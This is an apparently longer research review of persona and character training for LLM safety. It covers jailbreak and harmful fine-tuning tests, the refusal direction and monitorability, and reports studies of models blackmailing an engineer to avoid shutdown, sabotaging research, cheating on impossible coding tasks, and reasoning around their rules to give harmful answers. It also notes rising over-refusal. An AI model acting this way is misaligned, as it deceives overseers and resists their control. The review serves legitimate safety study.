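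*A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities". This idea can be tested by changing one trait and checking whether the others change with it. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, mapped how models represent the Big Five personality traits and traits such as evil and sycophancy. The map was highly stable between aligned models and versions corrupted by fine-tuning, which fits the claim that training moves a model among personas it already represents and doesn't have to build new ones.

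Merzouk and colleagues report that *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that using prompts to shift a model's Big Five traits can reduce both safety and utility. Personality and harmlessness are therefore connected in some way, but none of this work examined a model trained with LPA.

### Whether refusal is one thing

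LPA's promise depends on refusals of different harms having a common cause. If a model refused fraud and explosives for entirely separate reasons, 66 remarks about character would be unlikely to affect both. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. They collected ten responses per prompt from 61 configurations of 16 models, run at several sampling settings.

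Zhang and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scales that explain why some configurations refuse what others answer. The first scale accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second, well above their threshold of 3 for treating safety as one-dimensional. Configurations that refused one type of harm generally refused the others too. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

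This is encouraging for LPA, but it compares different models, while LPA changes a single model. A company that collects a lot of refusal data about weapons probably collects a lot about fraud as well. The two kinds of refusal would then be correlated across companies even if they were quite separate inside each model.

Later work with more models found more than one scale. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 language models' answers to HarmBench prompts, as scored by the HELM Safety leaderboard. They then tested how well statistical models predicted answers held back from the analysis. The best model with one scale had a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better), and a model with separate scales for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests had a log-loss of 0.258.

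Much of the separation comes from copyright prompts, where results depend partly on whether a model has memorised the text. When Stewart and colleagues removed those prompts, two scales still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). In the three-scale model, the scales for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Refusals of dangerous requests therefore look closely related but not identical, so LPA could still have a broad effect.

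*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for LPA. In an analysis of 134 models, three factors explained the scores on eight safety benchmarks: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measured nearly the same thing, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, fell on the same factor but correlated negatively with both, at about −0.7. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more of these harmless ones.

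The models that did better on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless requests. If LPA moves a model along this common scale, greater strictness would explain both its low ASR and its broad effect on many kinds of harm. The one-dimension finding thus supports this explanation at least as well as the idea that LPA gives the model a better character.

### What a model's self-description is worth

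LPA trains a model on what it reports about itself, but such reports are poor evidence of how a model behaves, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier work. Tosato and colleagues found that models' personality scores vary with the wording and order of the questions and with the preceding conversation. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that self-reported traits often fail to predict what a model does.

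These findings count against the persona account more than against LPA's results. A model can say that it respects others without that answer being connected to its other behaviour, and training it to repeat the answer might then change only the answer. But in the LPA experiments, refusals also changed. The disturbance may force the training to alter something deeper than the reply, as it is meant to. Showing that this deeper thing is personality would require testing behaviour unrelated to harm. A model that had really become more conscientious might check its work more often or finish more of a long task, but neither LPA paper measures this.

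In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality either by describing it in the prompt or by steering, which adds a trait's direction to the model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when described in a prompt but the most dangerous when produced by steering. The direction for conscientiousness pointed away from refusal more strongly than that of any other trait, and only the direction for neuroticism pointed towards it.

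LPA trains for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). According to the geometry Li and colleagues found, steering a model directly towards that personality should make it less safe. They claim this only for Llama-3.1-8B, and steering had much less effect on the Gemma and Qwen models they tested. LPA also changes the weights rather than adding a fixed direction, so it can work differently. But their result makes it hard to believe that LPA works on Llama models just by strengthening the traits named in its statements.

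### The missing comparison

The most direct test would compare what LPA changes inside a model with the refusal direction that Yu and colleagues measured. Merzouk and colleagues name such a comparison as the natural next step and have not yet reported one. Let r be the refusal direction and d the average change that LPA makes to the activations when the model is about to disagree with a statement. The comparison is then the cosine of the angle between them,

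cos(d, r) = d·r / (‖d‖ ‖r‖).

A cosine near 1 would mean that learning to reject bad traits is largely learning to refuse, while one near 0 would mean that LPA protects the model in some other way. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.2 would be a notable overlap. Repeating the measurement on the irrelevant and shuffled variants would show whether any overlap comes from the traits or from LAT in general.

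To test whether the protection depends on refusal, a researcher could erase the refusal direction from the LPA model while it answers harmful prompts, as Yu and colleagues did with other defences. An overlap alone wouldn't prove this dependence. If the LPA model then became easy to misuse, as the targeted LAT model did, its safety would rest mainly on the refusal mechanism built by earlier training. If it kept refusing, the case that personality contributes separately would be much stronger.

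## Rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic conversations

A model's self-description is a poor guide to its behaviour, so a more direct approach than LPA's is to reward the model for behaving well in realistic conversations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that call for traits such as honesty and fairness, then tested whether the model also behaved better elsewhere.

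The idea comes from emergent misalignment, where narrow training can make bad behaviour spread. The researchers wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads the same way.

They first checked whether different kinds of good behaviour go together, by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of honesty, cheating, safety and similar matters. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, so a model's rank on one usually gives very little information about its rank on another. A single underlying scale still explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15.3% to 20.8% it explained in randomly shuffled scores. This connection is much looser than the one Zhang and colleagues found between refusals of different harms, and it gives only a weak reason to expect good behaviour to spread.

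### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of fifteen traits. Some are familiar goals of safety research, such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction, oversight and shutdown). Others are closer to professional skill, such as "dense usefulness" (fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer) and "bounded initiative" (moving an unclear task forward in steps that people can review and undo).

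They also described twelve domains: health, law, education, engineering, business, scientific research, mathematics, creative writing, art, games, national security and AI research. Fifteen traits and twelve domains give 180 pairings. For each conversation, a language model receives one trait description and one domain description and writes a situation that tests the trait in that domain. For truthfulness, one conversation might require correcting an unsupported medical claim, and another might require separating measured results from assumed ones.

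The generator is instructed to write difficult cases with competing values, conflicting interests, adversarial framing or uncertain facts. Neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal should be enough. Each conversation comes with its own grading criteria, which describe what a good answer does and which failures it avoids.

### From a conversation to a reward

In one published example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The assistant has previously cited a 2020 trial showing large benefits, and the user can't find it. The user asks whether the trial is real and wants only claims that will stand up to checking. The trait is truthfulness and the domain is health. A good answer has to meet four criteria:

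1. Clearly retract the claim about the trial.
2. Avoid invented citations, links and unsupported precision.
3. Summarise the evidence with suitable caution, separating Crohn's disease from ulcerative colitis, a related illness.
4. Offer only claims that the user can check and defend.

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't give the formula that turns these criteria into a reward. As an illustration, suppose each criterion is worth a quarter of the reward and the model writes four answers whose rewards average 0.56. One common form of reinforcement learning compares each reward with this average and makes answers that scored above it more likely.

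| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Difference from average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retracts the claim and cautiously summarises the evidence on both diseases | 4 | 1.00 | +0.44 |
| Retracts the claim but leaves out ulcerative colitis | 3 | 0.75 | +0.19 |
| Declines to discuss medicine | 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Defends the trial with an invented link | 0 | 0.00 | −0.56 |

The refusal meets two criteria, because it contains no invented details and no claims, but it still scores below average. Criteria that reward useful content therefore discourage needless refusals, much as multiplying safety by helpfulness does in Yuan and colleagues' reward. This only works if the model sometimes writes something better than a refusal. If all four answers were refusals, each would match the average and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

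In the other published example, which is about engineering, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware. The criteria reward the lowest-risk plan that works. If that plan involves firmware, the update should go only to a few robots at their chargers, with a way to stop and undo it.

### Harmful requests in the data

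Neither of the two published conversations contains a harmful prompt, and none of the fifteen trait definitions mentions refusing one. The closest is human-protective helpfulness, which requires the model to solve a task without "invoking harm, coercion, or dehumanization". But the generator had to include adversarial framing, and one of the domains is national security, so some of the other conversations probably contain requests for harmful help, though Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many.

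Their refusal figures give an indirect estimate. They tested seven of the traits on new conversations from the same collection. Depending on the trait, the comparison model, which had no trait training, refused 1.5% to 5.9% of these conversations, and the trained model refused 3.2% to 10.0%. If many of the conversations had been plain requests for weapons or malware, both models would probably have refused far more often. But the seven traits don't include human-protective helpfulness, where harmful requests would be most likely.

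A bigger uncertainty is what the other 95% of the reinforcement-learning data contains. It is OpenAI's standard mixture, which the paper doesn't describe and which may well include ordinary refusal training. The study therefore tests what training for beneficial traits adds to a normal training run. Like the LPA experiments, it doesn't show that a developer could leave out harmful prompts altogether.

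### Results beyond the training conversations

The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard data mixture. On the new trait conversations, the trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

| Trait | What earns a high score | Baseline | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Claiming no more than the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
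| Metacognitive transparency | Showing assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | Accepting correction, oversight and shutdown | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spotting hazards early and choosing reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protecting the weaker party | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Preferring open criteria to rank and prestige | 0.515 | 0.752 |
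| Universalizable fairness | Applying standards that would still look fair with the parties swapped | 0.532 | 0.764 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues expected these gains because the model was trained on similar conversations. The more important test used 53 evaluations unrelated to how the dataset was built. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple testing, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the evaluations on which the model got worse, which a developer would want to know.

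The evaluations cover deception, sycophancy, medical advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Few of the named evaluations resemble HarmBench. The closest is AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools, and both models scored near the maximum on it. The researchers used a small version of StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests, to compare existing models, but they don't report the trained model's score on it.

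Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT traffic or other production sources. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The improvement on production data is evidence against the idea that the model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test. The smaller gain also suggests that a developer should expect much less improvement in ordinary use than the overall average.

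### Training on health alone

The dataset's twelve domains overlap with many evaluations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two versions on narrower data. One version, trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science, improved about as much on health evaluations as the full version did.

The other used only health conversations and was tested on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It did better than the baseline on 17 of them, by an average of 11.3 points, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. Four of the results show how uneven the gains were:

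| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's values and aims | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The first is large and hard to explain by overlap in subject matter, because a conversation about symptoms contains no coding tests to cheat on. Still, a model that learns to admit it can't verify a medical trial might also be more willing to admit it can't make a program pass its tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this possibility as part of their hypothesis, since they expect a few general traits to govern many behaviours.

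This makes the result less directly useful to someone interested in harmful prompts. Honesty about a medical trial is closer to honesty about code than to refusing to help build a bomb. A truthful, cautious and transparent model could still give accurate instructions for something dangerous.

Behaviour that a model learns in graded tasks doesn't always carry over to ordinary conversations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated in other graded tasks, but it still refused an ordinary user who asked for help with a terrorist plot.

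### Was it the reward?

The trained model differed from the baseline in both its conversations and its reward, and either could have caused the gains. To separate the two, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult conversations was therefore not enough without the trait reward.

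The capability results are more puzzling:

| Test | Baseline | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Of the four gains, only those on GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro are statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues reasonably conclude only that trait training did not damage the abilities they tested. Still, seven points is a large gain in software engineering from replacing a twentieth of the data with conversations about traits such as fairness and caution. Traits such as careful planning may help a model to program, or the two training runs may have ended at different levels for unrelated reasons.

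The published error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so some of the 9.1-point average gain might be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because three models trained with trait rewards (on all domains, without health and science, and on health alone) improved by similar amounts, while the model trained with the helpfulness reward did not.

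### How much is extra refusal?

A model can do well on many safety evaluations just by refusing more often. The trained model's refusal rate on the alignment evaluations was 23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In representative everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Refusals rose much more on some evaluations than on others. They rose from 7.0% to 40.0% on emotional reliance, which tests how a model responds to users who depend on it too much, and from 14.5% to 30.6% on deceptive tool use. Refusing may be appropriate in both. The rise from 0.7% to 8.5% on medical questions is harder to defend, because the training was supposed to reward useful answers there, although some of those questions may require a doctor.

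To check whether refusals explain the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither refused. The trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 test the traits used in training. The average gain was 0.199 on those seven and only 0.061 on the other 13.

The average for those 13 also hides large differences. Scores rose by 0.218 on impossible coding tasks and by 0.054 on mental-health conversations. They barely changed on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of other aims (+0.002), or on deception in written reasoning (−0.003), and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models rose by 0.016. On these last three evaluations, extra refusals may account for most of the improvement.

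This comparison leaves out every prompt that the trained model refused and the baseline answered. The baseline may have behaved worst on those prompts, and refusing may have been the best response to them. The figures still support the researchers' conclusion that refusals can't explain all the gains. They also show that answers outside the trained traits improved less than the overall averages suggest.

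Another worry is that the model learned to hide its misbehaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a second model monitor its written reasoning and final behaviour, and measured

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

Monitorability is the share of bad behaviour that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour that it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. After training, monitorability rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming evaluation, while the rate of misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. On deceptive tool use, monitorability rose from 0.858 to 0.888 and misbehaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. The trained model still misbehaved often on both evaluations, but its misbehaviour had not become harder to detect.

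### Resistance to harmful persona prompts

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tested whether prompts could undo the trained model's good behaviour. They put one of three persona prompts before each conversation. The first, a harmful medical persona, steers the model towards inaccurate or misleading advice, such as sending patients to the wrong level of care or leaving out important considerations. The second is meant to produce mental-health responses that OpenAI disallows. The third encourages careful medical advice, to test whether the model will still take on a helpful role.

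The scores below are averages over five health and mental-health evaluations, and higher is better.

| Persona prompt | Baseline | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona cut the baseline's score by 64% and the trained model's by 26%. The trained model's score fell by 0.132 less than the baseline's (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). Under the mental-health persona, it fell by 0.178 less (0.069 to 0.287).

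The trained model resisted the harmful roles more than the baseline did, but it was just as easy to steer towards careful advice: the helpful persona raised both models' scores by almost the same amount. The trained model therefore hadn't simply become worse at following prompts that set a role. The persona account would predict this result if training had made the harmful character harder to bring out, but other explanations fit too.

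The protection varied between evaluations. On an internal version of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the harmful medical persona lowered the trained model's score by 0.26, not much less than the baseline's drop of 0.34. On the evaluation of disallowed mental-health responses, the trained model's score fell by 0.05 and the baseline's by 0.26.

All five evaluations come from a domain that the trait conversations covered. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a version without health and science, but they don't report running the same persona prompts on it, which would have shown whether resistance carries over to a new domain.

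### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Someone with access to a model's weights, or to a company's fine-tuning service, can attack the model by training it further. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, then measured how far the models' scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
| --- | --- | --- |
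| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about values and aims | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice when fine-tuned to do so, so trait training offers little protection against that kind of direct attack. But the damage spread less in the trait-trained model, whose scores on the three evaluations outside health fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the first model.

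However, this comparison differs from the one used in the rest of the study. Jagadeesh and colleagues state in their blog post that the first model had no reinforcement learning. The trained model had gone through the full run, of which 95% was standard data, so the standard data might account for much of the difference. This is a serious possibility because OpenAI had earlier found that the effects of narrow harmful training spread more strongly in a version of o3-mini that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that ordinary refusal training can also limit the spread.

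The baseline trained entirely on standard data would be a better control, and the researchers already had it. Fine-tuning it on the same bad advice would show how much the traits contribute. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make good behaviour harder to undo.

### What this says about jailbreaks

In the persona experiment, an added prompt asks for bad answers, as a jailbreak might, but most of the underlying questions are presumably ordinary health questions rather than harmful prompts. The score measures answer quality, not the share of harmful prompts that succeed, so it can't be converted into an ASR or compared with LPA's results.

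Even as a test of persona prompts, it is a mild one. The researchers wrote two harmful prompts and applied them unchanged. An attacker would try many versions and keep whichever worked best. If a persona prompt succeeded only 5% of the time, 40 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Real attempts are not independent, but a defence can do much worse against adaptive attacks than fixed ones, as Han and colleagues found with consistency training. Optimised strings such as GCG's are even less like anything in the trait study, because they don't ask the model to play a role.

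Jagadeesh and colleagues call for stronger prompt attacks. A useful next experiment would be to test the beneficial-trait model, the baseline and the model trained with the helpfulness reward against HarmBench's direct requests, GCG and PAIR, and then against an adaptive attacker that searches for weaknesses in each model. The helpfulness model saw the same conversations, so if the beneficial-trait model did better, the advantage would have to come from rewarding the traits. Until someone runs such a test, developers have good reason to try beneficial-trait training for honesty and careful advice, but much less reason to rely on it against jailbreaks.

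## Training character from written principles and holding it in place

Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of good traits and used them to grade a model's answers. A developer can also have a model write the training answers by following written principles. When the principles describe an assistant's values and manner, this is called character training. A developer who wants to avoid training on harmful prompts needs to know whether the learned character makes the model refuse harm, and whether it lasts when someone tries to break it.

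### Principles in place of human labels

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its "constitution" is a list of principles in ordinary language. A model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. For reinforcement learning, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human judgements of which answer is less harmful.

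People therefore no longer had to label harm, but the method still needed harmful prompts so that the model would have harmful answers to correct.

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues tried reducing the constitution to one general principle, "do what's best for humanity". *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that a single broad principle can shape a model's behaviour. The principle generalised only partly, since more detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

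### Open Character Training in three stages

Large companies train their assistants' characters but don't publish the full details. Maiya and colleagues built the first open version of this training and applied it to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model on eleven personas. Some are mainly styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or mathematical. Three concern values: "loving", "flourishing" (which puts humanity's wellbeing first) and "misaligned" (which disguises bad advice as help).

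The first stage is to write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous persona's statements is that it isn't afraid to tease gently. The statements are a little like LPA's questionnaire items, but the model has to act on them, not just agree with them.

In the second stage, a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Preference training (DPO) then treats the teacher's answer as the chosen one and the small model's answer as the rejected one. The main part of the loss is

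−log σ( β [ log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) ] ),

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer 100 times more likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.34. The small model learns to answer in character without the constitution in front of it.

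In the third stage, the model writes about itself. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten prompts, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography covering its character and beliefs, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also had two copies of the model hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations, then fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 texts. The aim is for the model to fill in details of the character that ten statements can't cover.

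None of this requires a collection of harmful prompts, though a developer could include some among the prompts written for a constitution. As with LPA, the starting models had already learned to refuse. In one published example, the original Llama model refuses to say where to buy steroids, and its character-trained versions also refuse, each in its own tone. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content.

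### What the persistence tests measure

*Open Character Training* reports better robustness to "adversarial prompting", but the test measured whether models kept their personas, not whether they resisted jailbreaks. The researchers took 500 ordinary prompts and added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. They then used a separate classifier to identify which of the eleven personas each answer came from. Across the three models, character training kept the persona recognisable more often than a system prompt or steering did.

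In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the classifier's precision and recall. A score of 1 means the classifier identified every persona correctly.

| Model | After preference training | After introspection as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
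| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The introspective text clearly helps the persona last, but these scores don't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. A misaligned persona that keeps giving sabotaged advice scores as well as a loving persona that stays kind, and a loving persona that gently explained how to make a weapon would also score well.

Maiya and colleagues also measured character without relying on the models' descriptions of themselves. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, then had a judge model identify the chosen trait from the answer. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This is better evidence of a changed character than a questionnaire, but it still only covers how the models answer ordinary prompts.

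The paper reports that only the misaligned persona had a notable loss of ability, but its table shows that Qwen's score also fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score dropped from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The flourishing persona is supposed to tell hard truths, so a developer should test honesty directly rather than infer it from the constitution.

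### Teaching reasons as well as actions

A character is most useful in situations that its training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied such situations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They mainly tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an autonomous agent does something seriously wrong in a fictional dilemma, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and averaged its rate of misaligned behaviour over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

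| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though the dilemmas in them closely resembled the test. To get answers that included reasoning, the researchers put instructions about ethics in the system prompt while a model wrote the answers. They removed the instructions before training, so the trained model had to learn to reason this way by default.

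In the advice data, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself can act. Training on this data still matched the larger dataset with about a 28th of the tokens, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

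Training directly on near-copies of the test made the model look safer than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on near-copies. Similarly, a defence tuned on one family of attacks can work against those attacks but fail against others.

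Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They suspect a model falls back on what it learned from fiction and the web when its later training doesn't cover a situation. In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation well.

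In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic's conversations for such training mostly contain a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, so the documents supplement harmful prompts rather than replace them. Kutasov and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for jailbreaks. Their results are good evidence that what a model learns from reasons and character descriptions can carry over to new dilemmas, but refusing a persuasive user is a different task from declining to blackmail someone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models still sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

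### Disagreeable users and calm assistants

Character training can also make a model less safe. Developers who want a supportive assistant often fine-tune it on warm, empathetic conversations, in which the assistant mostly goes along with the user. Cheung and Yang (2026) suspected that this teaches models to comply as well as to be warm. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, they tried to separate the two by changing the conversations.

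They took about 3,000 exchanges from a public chat dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each user's message to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, while keeping the request the same. It then rewrote the assistant's reply to be warm and calm without giving in to the user's framing. The user has low agreeableness here, so the method doesn't contradict LPA, which trains the model itself to be agreeable.

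Cheung and Yang compared the full method with ordinary warmth training and with a version that rewrote only the users' messages. They call the figures below jailbreak success rates, but the 300 test prompts are plain harmful instructions, so the figures are attack success rates for direct requests.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
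| None (starting model) | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary warmth | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Disagreeable user only | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Disagreeable user, calm assistant | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

The full method beat ordinary warmth training on every model, although the difference on Qwen could be due to chance. Compared with the starting models, it helped a lot on Llama and Mistral and not at all on SmolLM3 and Qwen. Rewriting only the user's messages to be disagreeable worked better than the full method on three of the four models, but it mostly failed to keep the assistant warm, which is the main purpose of the calm replies.

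A second test used 265 prompts, 165 of which used attack styles such as persuasion and persona prompts. The full method lowered the attack success rate of all four starting models, but the rate stayed above 60% on SmolLM3, Llama and Mistral. On Qwen it fell from 78.5% to 37.7%, while ordinary warmth training lowered it further, to 32.1%. The paper's claim that the full method improves both measures on all four models therefore doesn't hold against either comparison.

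The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. Both tests count an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". A model trained to be warm may apologise more often, whatever it says next. In one published example, the trained model apologises, says it doesn't understand a request about torture, and offers to help if the user explains further. That is better than answering, but it is hardly a firm refusal. HarmBench's classifier would give more convincing figures.

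The Llama result is still notable because that model initially complied with nearly every harmful request. Most other methods here strengthen existing refusals. Cheung and Yang used no safety labels and describe their source chats as free of harmful prompts, so their method comes closer than LPA to producing refusals in a model that rarely refuses. But GPT-4o's instructions included refusing harmful requests when needed, and the data may also partly reflect its own tendency to refuse.

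### When later training works against the character

Developers keep training models after giving them a character, and anyone can fine-tune an open model. One experiment, reported in a forum post, tested how Maiya and colleagues' released personas respond to further training. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and its eleven character-trained versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. They then asked general questions to check for emergent misalignment, which is misalignment that spreads beyond the subject of the training.

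A judge model rated 7.0% of Qwen's answers as critically misaligned when Qwen had no character training. Every persona lowered that rate, and the humorous persona lowered it most, to 4.4%. Even the mathematical and poetic personas helped, so good values can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results, except that the sarcastic persona made the misalignment far worse.

The experiment lacks a control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral text. This control matters because extra training of any kind might make a model slower to change afterwards. The scores measure how far bad behaviour spreads after harmful training, so they don't give an ASR for any jailbreak.

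Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a more direct test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including one to avoid harm, using documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked whether answers followed the constitution. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of harmful requests reworded in a certain style, and the character-trained models resisted these requests too.

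They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests in that style, while still rewarding refusals when the same requests came in plain form. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the rewarded style, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. By step 120 the rates were about equal. In another version, they also kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change further, but the character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65% of requests in the rewarded style by step 120.

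Even the slower start may have little to do with the rule about harm, because a model that went through character training without that rule changed about as slowly. Together with the results for the humorous and poetic personas, this suggests that a good part of the protection comes from having been trained at all, or from some general effect of learning a character.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued in their written reasoning that their rules didn't cover the request. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. A developer who monitors the reasoning could spot these excuses, but the constitution evidently gave the models rules to argue around without stopping them from answering.

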